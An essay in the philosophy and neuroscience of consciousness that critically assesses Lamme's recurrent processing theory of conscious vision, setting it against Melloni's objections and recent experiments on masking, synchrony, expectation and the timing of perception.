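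But people consciously see faces on blank backgrounds too. If the feedforward sweep can both separate and recognize such a face, incremental grouping can't explain the experience of seeing it. Lamme considers a similar case, a black line on a white page, and answers that a precise percept still requires the brain to combine representations of the line at several spatial scales, along with its colour, depth and relation to the background. He adds that lines are easier to mask than faces, which suggests that seeing them takes more processing than one might expect. The answer is plausible, but it shifts the mark of seeing from figure-ground segregation to integration in general, which is harder to test.

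Grouping might also occur without awareness in the cases Lamme does tie to conscious seeing. Most of the evidence for the best-known candidate, the Kanizsa triangle, has not held up. Kimchi and colleagues (2018) tested simpler groupings, based on similar brightness or on physical connections between elements. A grouping that people reported not seeing influenced their response to a later grouping when masks came before and after the display, but not when continuous flash suppression was used.

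Lamme could object that reporting nothing is a weaker standard than performing at chance. He could also question whether these were incremental groupings, because a neuron tuned to broad stripes might respond directly to alternating bright and dark columns. I find the second reply more convincing, but it needs an independent way to tell which groupings are incremental. Otherwise he could relabel any grouping found without awareness as a base grouping.

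In his 2025 statement, Lamme concedes a good deal on whether recurrence is sufficient for consciousness. He says that some recurrent interactions probably remain even in deep unconsciousness, and that recurrent interactions also occur in the spinal cord, which nobody expects to have experiences. The theory therefore has to specify how much recurrence is needed and of what kind, which he calls the "missing ingredient problem".

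Binocular rivalry, in which perception alternates between different images shown to the two eyes, gives reason for caution. Researchers once linked changes in early visual activity during rivalry directly to conscious perception, but *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* notes that such changes persist under anaesthesia, and reports a similar result for suppression in mice. Figure-ground modulation is a different signal and did disappear under anaesthesia, but these findings show that a correlate of seeing may not require consciousness.

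*Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* raises the problem that if recurrent processing indicates experience even when people deny having one, no evidence apart from the recurrence itself can confirm that they had it. More recordings would not solve this. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues interpret the same findings differently in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (2025). They propose that an experience needs both content organized in the right way and access to that content by other systems in the brain, so perceptual organization without access would be unconscious. Their proposal and Lamme's theory explain equally well why masking abolishes seeing, and they differ only over stimuli that the brain organizes but the person does not report.

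### From kinds of processing to degrees of visibility

Lamme's treatment of those stimuli changed between 2010 and 2020. His earlier four stages followed the path of the signals through the brain. The 2015 essay drops the numbered stages and ties visual functions to kinds of processing. It attributes categorization to the feedforward sweep and incremental grouping to recurrent connections. *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* returns to four numbered stages but defines them by how visible the stimulus is.

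| Stage | 2010: where signals travel | 2020: status of the stimulus | Visual functions added, according to the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward through early visual areas | Fully invisible | Feature detection, categorization, base grouping |
| 2 | Forward as far as frontal and motor areas | Subjectively invisible | Interference and some inference |
| 3 | Back and forth among visual areas | Unattended but otherwise visible | Perceptual organization |
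| 4 | Back and forth among visual, frontal and parietal areas | Seen and attended | None |

In the 2020 scheme, a stimulus is fully invisible if d′ is zero. It is subjectively invisible if people do better than chance but report no awareness of it, or are no more confident when right than when wrong. Stage 4 adds only cognitive functions such as working memory and report.

The first two stages therefore mean different things in the two schemes. A fully masked stimulus that briefly activates the frontal cortex is at Stage 2 in the 2010 scheme but Stage 1 in the 2020 scheme. Stages 3 and 4 correspond more closely, although the later paper defines them by attention rather than by the extent of recurrence.

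Lamme places unattended stimuli above masked ones because a person can make an unattended stimulus visible by attending to it, while no effort will reveal one hidden by an effective mask. This shows that the two kinds of invisibility have different causes, but not that the unattended stimulus was already conscious. Lamme mostly leaves that question aside in the 2020 paper, though he says he favours a boundary between Stages 2 and 3.

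The main experiment behind the ordering, by Fahrenfort and colleagues (2017), compared masking with the attentional blink, in which reporting one target makes people miss another that follows soon after. Kanizsa figures and control figures let the researchers separate brain signals for the contrast of the Pac-Man shapes from signals for the illusory figure. The contrast signal survived both manipulations. Masking disrupted the signal for the illusory figure, but the attentional blink did not.

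This is strong evidence that the visual system can organize an image without the attention needed to report it. But as with the unnoticed squares in Lamme's earlier experiment, the recordings can't show whether people experienced the figures they missed, so they can't establish whether perceptual organization is sufficient for seeing.

The 2020 paper has had some influence outside vision science. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues include organized, integrated perceptual representations among their indicators of consciousness in AI systems. They derive this indicator from recurrent processing theory and credit Lamme.

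By 2025 Lamme had returned to the stages of 2010 and stated plainly that consciousness arises at Stage 3, with recurrence among visual areas. He no longer holds that feedback must reach V1. The V1 recordings remain his main evidence that recurrence accompanies seeing, but a lack of modulation there would no longer prove that a person saw nothing. He acknowledged that the dispute over unreported stimuli had become almost "a matter of taste", and proposed judging theories by how well they explain features of experience such as its unity. He argues that recurrence within the visual cortex explains how colour, shape and identity come together in one face, and that theories centred on frontal areas do not. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of global workspace theory, replied that a theory of consciousness need not explain perceptual organization, only what makes it conscious.

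## Three theses about consciousness and Melloni's objections

Lamme draws three general theses from the link between perceptual organization and seeing, and he labels them STERP, SUPER and LEARN. They concern the kind of processing consciousness depends on, what consciousness is good for and how it changes the brain. All three go well beyond the grouping experiments.

### STERP: distance and time

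STERP is the thesis that conscious representations depend on recurrent processing that extends over space and time. Lamme argues that grouping needs consciousness because of the distance between the interacting neurons and the number of steps their interaction takes, having ruled out complexity as the reason.

He calculates the distance for the 4-degree textured square from the V1 experiments. A millimetre of human V1 covers about 0.2 degrees in that part of the visual field, so neurons responding to opposite edges of the square are about 4 / 0.2 = 20 millimetres apart. A signal in a feedback fibre, travelling at 3.5 metres per second, would cover that distance in about 6 milliseconds. A signal in a horizontal fibre, travelling at a tenth of that speed, would take about 57 milliseconds.

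These numbers are rough because the recordings came from monkeys, feedback goes up to a higher area and down again rather than straight across, and a neuron in the middle of the square is only 10 millimetres from the nearest edge. Travel time accounts for only part of the 100 milliseconds or so before V1 distinguishes figure from background. The rest would have to come from repeated exchanges between neurons.

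Distance alone can't be enough for consciousness, because the feedforward sweep carries signals from the back of the brain to the front, much further than 20 millimetres, and Lamme holds that it produces no experience. His thesis therefore depends mostly on recurrence, but the evidence he cites for STERP mostly concerns distance and duration.

Some of that evidence comes from Faivre and Koch (2014), in *Temporal structure coding with and without awareness*. They showed people pairs of disks that alternated between positions, which normally looks like movement, and sometimes hid the disks using continuous flash suppression. People then watched an ambiguous display that could appear to move horizontally or vertically. When the disks had been visible, people tended to see the display move in the direction other than that of the disks, at intervals between pairs of 100, 400, 800 and 1,200 milliseconds.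 When the disks had been invisible, only the 100-millisecond interval had this effect.

Lamme reports the same limits for a second experiment, on walking figures made of 15 moving dots, but the intervals there were different. An unseen walker influenced whether people judged the next one to be male or female if each walking cycle took 1 second, but not if it took 3. Unconscious vision therefore has no single time limit. (The limit for walkers may be shorter than a second, since part of a cycle might be enough to reveal the walker's sex.)

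Slower motion is also a weaker signal, so flash suppression might have made it too weak to have an effect. Faivre and Koch think a shorter window for combining events is the more likely explanation, because the effect of the disks vanished abruptly instead of declining as the interval grew. They say that global workspace theory and Tononi's integrated information theory both predict this. The result is decent evidence for a link between consciousness and longer integration, but it gives no reason to prefer Lamme's theory.

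The evidence on distance is more awkward for Lamme. King and colleagues (2013) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of patients with disorders of consciousness. They converted each signal into simple shapes, such as up-down-up, and measured how strongly the shapes at one electrode were related to those at another. According to Lamme, information shared over 10 centimetres or more distinguished minimally conscious patients from vegetative ones and helped to predict which vegetative patients would recover. The location of the electrodes hardly mattered. Lamme concludes that consciousness exists wherever neurons share information over such distances, and wonders in a note whether a 10-centimetre piece of cortex kept alive in a dish might be conscious.

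But 10 centimetres is five times the width of the square in V1, and long enough to connect visual areas with distant parts of the brain. The theory that exchanges among visual areas are enough for experience does not predict that consciousness depends on such long connections. Global workspace theory explains the result at least as well, although the fact that location does not matter is evidence against a special role for the frontal cortex.

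Lamme's best defence would be that King and colleagues measured whether a patient was conscious at all, not what makes a particular sight conscious. Long-range exchange may be a sign of a working cortex, in which local recurrence can produce a visual experience. This defence is reasonable, but it means the 10-centimetre result provides little evidence about the scale of recurrence needed for seeing.

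In another note Lamme speculates that the scale of the exchange in time and space might be critical. There might be no experience if a plant exchanged the same amount of information much more slowly than a brain, or a supercomputer much faster, or if the exchange took place over the smaller space of a microchip or the larger space of the internet. He offers no evidence for this. Masking and anaesthesia don't test it, because they change whether recurrent processing takes place. A test would have to change the speed or size of that processing and keep everything else the same.

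STERP also leaves it unclear whether consciousness comes in degrees. Lamme writes that the longer visual operations take and the further they reach, "the more conscious these operations become". Elsewhere he suggests that the change could be abrupt, because recurrent networks are nonlinear and can switch suddenly between states, much as steadily warming water starts to boil. Consciousness could begin at a threshold even if the extent of processing grows gradually, but then an operation already past the threshold would not become more conscious by taking longer. Lamme says that the necessary extent "remains to be specified", and until it is, STERP can't settle a disputed case.

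### SUPER: what one module cannot do

SUPER concerns the function of consciousness. According to this thesis, a representation requires consciousness, and produces experience, as soon as no single dedicated module can provide it and several have to interact. Lamme's example is a camouflaged animal in a forest that differs only slightly from its surroundings in texture or motion. The visual system can find it only by flexibly combining the responses of many neurons.

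Face neurons in monkeys illustrate how such processing might develop. At first they signal only that a face is there. Their responses begin to distinguish expressions and viewpoints about 50 milliseconds later, and individuals from any viewpoint after a delay of about 200 milliseconds. By then the neurons have had time to exchange signals with neurons elsewhere. This fits SUPER, but the timing alone can't show that the exchange produces the finer distinctions or that an experience accompanies them.

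Mudrik, Faivre and Koch (2014) reviewed the evidence and found that integration does not always need consciousness. Consciousness was more likely to be necessary when stimuli were complex or new. This supports Lamme's idea that consciousness helps with unfamiliar problems, but only as a tendency. SUPER is stricter, since it holds that consciousness is necessary whenever one module is not enough.

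An obvious objection is that people also see things that pose no problem, such as a black line on a white page. V1 neurons detect the line and its orientation within a few impulses. Lamme again answers that a precise percept of the line requires integration. He notes that people with blindsight can distinguish lines of different orientations, but usually less well than people who see them, which suggests that the unconscious representation lacks something.

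He also cites a 2002 experiment by Li and colleagues in which people could spot animals or vehicles in natural scenes while attending to another task, but could not tell a large T from an L. Shapes that look simple can evidently be demanding. But the experiment manipulated attention, which Lamme elsewhere distinguishes from consciousness, so it doesn't show that the letters needed more conscious processing than the animals did.

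Lamme offers a better answer in the essay itself, where he writes that the visual system always integrates as much as it can unless something interrupts it. On that view, people see the line because integration happens by default, even when a task doesn't require it. This answers the objection, but it separates two claims that SUPER combines: that difficult visual problems need consciousness, and that consciousness arises when such problems do. The line is a counterexample only to the second claim.

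It is also unclear what the experience itself contributes. Lamme says the function of consciousness is to combine modules, but in his account recurrent signals combine them. If an experience merely accompanied those signals, the animal in the forest would be just as easy to find.

### LEARN: practice and automation

According to the LEARN thesis, conscious processing triggers learning that makes consciousness less necessary. When the brain often has to solve the same visual problem, it builds dedicated connections that solve it quickly and, eventually, unconsciously. Lamme compares this with motor skills, which at first take conscious practice and later run automatically.

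Lamme's evidence is that grouping and learning share many mechanisms. Horizontal connections can sprout new branches, and people get better at separating textures with practice. Grouping and learning also both involve the NMDA receptor, a protein that helps neurons strengthen their connections. Blocking it in monkeys reduced figure-ground modulation. In humans, low doses of ketamine, an anaesthetic that blocks the same receptor, made figure-ground segregation worse.

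Ketamine also interfered with learning to recognize Mooney figures, stark black-and-white versions of photographs that make little sense until the viewer has seen the original. Once people have learned a figure, their brains respond to it more as they do to the photograph. Low doses of ketamine disrupted this change in V1 but not in higher areas, which suggested to Lamme that the drug had impaired feedback to V1.

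This evidence makes a good case that recurrent processing and visual learning are connected. It is less certain that learning depends on the experience, since a shared receptor could support both without one causing the other. Lamme admits that the link is controversial, because many experiments have found perceptual learning from stimuli that people did not consciously notice. He asks whether those people had no experience of the stimuli or merely failed to attend to or access them. The question is fair, but it brings back the problem of confirming an experience that nobody reports. Unless that problem can be solved, no learning from such stimuli could count against LEARN.

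The thesis also conflicts with using grouping as a fixed mark of conscious vision. If practice can shift incremental grouping to a dedicated module, a beginner might need consciousness to group a textured square when an expert would not. The mark would then have to be how a particular brain performs the task at a particular time, which a list of visual functions could not identify. Lamme's monkeys were trained on textured figures, yet they still showed the late modulation, and it still disappeared when they missed a figure. If grouping does become automatic, that much practice was evidently not enough.

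Practice also doesn't seem to make what people see fade from experience. Melloni reports that training can lower the threshold for conscious perception, so that people need less sensory information to see a stimulus. If LEARN were right, we would expect "less phenomenality" instead. Lamme could say that the trained module now does its part unconsciously, while other parts of the brain produce the experience. But then the brain would be doing more of the work unconsciously without any reduction in experience.

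### Synchrony as the alternative

Melloni agrees that integration is important but points out that much of it is unconscious, as when signals from simpler neurons converge on a face neuron. She therefore distinguishes this local integration from integration across distant levels of the visual system, and links only the latter to consciousness.

Melloni notes that Lamme's STERP thesis brings him close to this view. For the mechanism, Lamme emphasizes feedback and horizontal connections, while Melloni proposes that groups of neurons become integrated through synchrony, when their activity rises and falls in step. In her experiments with masked words, people saw a word only when it produced a burst of long-distance synchrony in the gamma band, a range of fast brain rhythms. Unseen words produced only local gamma activity, even when the brain had processed their meaning.

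The two proposals are hard to separate because signals travelling back and forth could produce synchrony. In Fahrenfort's experiment on hidden faces, visible faces increased both recurrent signals and synchrony. A decisive test would have to disrupt one and leave the other intact. Lamme's reply to Melloni does not discuss synchrony, so he never says whether he regards it as a rival mechanism, a by-product of recurrence or part of how recurrence works.

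Melloni later helped run a large test that included synchrony. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, worked with proponents of both theories, who agreed in advance on the predictions and the criteria for failure. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and invented letter shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

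Integrated information theory predicted that areas specialized for faces or objects would stay synchronized with V1 and V2 as long as the picture was visible. Global workspace theory predicted a brief period of synchrony between those areas and the prefrontal cortex, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared. The synchrony measure chosen in advance supported neither prediction. It showed only early, brief synchrony at low frequencies, which was mostly part of the ordinary response to a new picture.

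A second measure tracked whether signal strength in two areas changed together. In recordings from electrodes inside the skull, it revealed brief gamma-band connections between object areas and early visual cortex, and between the prefrontal cortex and both face and object areas. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the experiment's lesson about measurement is more important than its lesson about the theories, and the disagreement between these two measures illustrates this.

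The experiment leaves Melloni's proposal largely unaffected. Ferrante and colleagues note that synchrony theory does not predict sustained connections, and Melloni had reported only a short burst of synchrony for words. The experiment also included no unseen pictures for comparison, so it can't show whether synchrony distinguishes seeing from not seeing, which is the question she and Lamme disagree on.

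### Expectation and the speed of seeing

Melloni's other main objection is that Lamme neglects what people already know. She illustrates this with a picture that looks like blobs until the reader turns it upside down and sees a face, apparently Lamme's. After that, the reader can see the face either way up.

She explains such effects with Bayes' rule, which combines earlier expectations with new evidence:

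p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) × p(scene).

Here the prior, p(scene), is how probable a scene was before the image arrived, and the likelihood, p(image | scene), is how probable the image is given that scene. Suppose an A is twice as likely as an H to produce a particular blurred image. If the two letters were equally probable beforehand, the chance that the letter is an A is 2/3. If the viewer was 90% sure beforehand that it would be an A, the chance is 18/19, or about 95%. Melloni identifies perception with the peak of the resulting distribution.

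Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain might do this. Higher areas predict the activity of lower ones, and the brain revises its predictions to reduce the errors. A good prediction should leave fewer errors and so speed up perception. In an experiment published in 2011, Melloni and colleagues showed people letters that they could see only by separating figure from background. Brain activity began to differ between seen and unseen letters after about 300 milliseconds when people had no expectation, and after about 200 when they had one. Melloni takes this as a challenge to theories that tie consciousness to a late, fixed time, and counts Lamme's among them.

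Lamme replies that he never claimed a fixed time for the onset of consciousness. He claims only that it follows the feedforward sweep and begins as soon as recurrent processing emerges. Poorer images delay recurrent signals in monkey V1, and in humans their timing varies with whether two stimuli seem simultaneous. This answers the objection, since even 200 milliseconds leaves time for the feedforward sweep to finish.

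More recent work suggests that seeing may take much longer. In 2019 Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog showed people a stream of paired vertical bars, with the first pair slightly out of line. People normally saw the misalignment carried along the stream. But when a pair up to 450 milliseconds later was misaligned the opposite way, the two misalignments cancelled out, and people could only guess the direction of the first. Michel and Doerig, in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, use late effects like this to argue against theories that place consciousness in sensory areas.

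This is a problem for Lamme because recurrent processing should have started long before the second misalignment appeared. He can't easily say that people briefly saw the first misalignment and then forgot it, because they were attending to the stream and trying to report what they saw, and he denies that people forget an experience of a masked target under those conditions. He could better reply that experience begins early and changes as more information arrives, so a late change in what people report doesn't show when they started to see. But he would still have to explain why people report no trace of the earlier experience.

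Other researchers doubt that seeing is generally so slow. Arstila and Railo (2026), in *Too slow to see?*, argue that conscious perception can emerge after about 200 milliseconds and that slower estimates rely too heavily on rare effects. Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams, in *On the speed of conscious perception*, call an estimate of 350 to 450 milliseconds premature and regard the question as unresolved. An onset near 200 milliseconds would fit Lamme's view well, but a typical onset near 400 would be a serious problem for it, since local recurrence starts much earlier.

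Lamme accepts that expectations shape what people see, as predictive coding holds, but insists that they do so unconsciously. For instance, showing one kind of stimulus more often is enough to bias perception. Melloni had anticipated this answer. She points out that readers are not conscious of analysing grammar, yet they couldn't consciously understand a sentence without doing so. The two largely agree that unconscious inference helps to determine what someone sees and that the experience is its result.

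A harder problem for Lamme is that predictions reach lower areas through feedback, which is central to his own theory of consciousness. If predictions are unconscious, some feedback must be unconscious too, and he does not say what distinguishes it from the feedback that produces an experience.

### Moments or a flow

Melloni also argues that experience flows. Someone watching a tennis match sees where the ball is, knows where it was a second ago and anticipates where it will land. She thinks a theory of consciousness should explain how experience combines the past, the present and the expected future.

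Her evidence comes from ambiguous pictures, which people can see in more than one way. Earlier pictures have two opposite effects on how people see the next one. Hysteresis makes them more likely to keep the same interpretation, and adaptation makes them more likely to switch. In a 2014 brain-imaging study by Melloni and colleagues, hysteresis involved a wide network of higher visual, frontal and parietal areas and depended on what people had consciously seen before. Adaptation was confined to early visual areas and occurred even when people had not consciously seen the relevant interpretation. She concludes that conscious processing keeps experience stable over time, while unconscious processing pushes it towards something new.

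Lamme sees a contradiction in this. If an experience is the result of unconscious inference, it arises at the end of that process and can't also be spread out over it. He compares vision to a series of snapshots. The eyes jump to a new position about three times a second, and people are effectively blind during each jump. He argues that even motion becomes a momentary signal in the brain, much like colour or shape, and that consciousness of the past is what we call memory.

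Lamme is right that hysteresis doesn't prove that experience flows, because a past experience can influence the present one without still being part of it. But his moments can't be instants, since STERP makes consciousness depend on processing that takes time. De Jong's *Conscious vision* argues that recent work on late changes in perception leads to an overly discrete and serial picture of consciousness. A similar objection may apply to Lamme's snapshots, because signals for colour, motion and identity need not all be ready at once.

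Melloni also objected that most experiments capture the moment when experience changes, not how it continues. Lamme does not answer this objection in his reply. Some evidence comes from the 2025 test, in which activity in posterior areas distinguished faces from objects for as long as the picture stayed on the screen, whereas prefrontal activity did so only briefly after the picture appeared. This fits a theory centred on visual areas. But information about which way a face was turned faded from the posterior recordings after about half a second, although the face was still on the screen and people could presumably still see its orientation.
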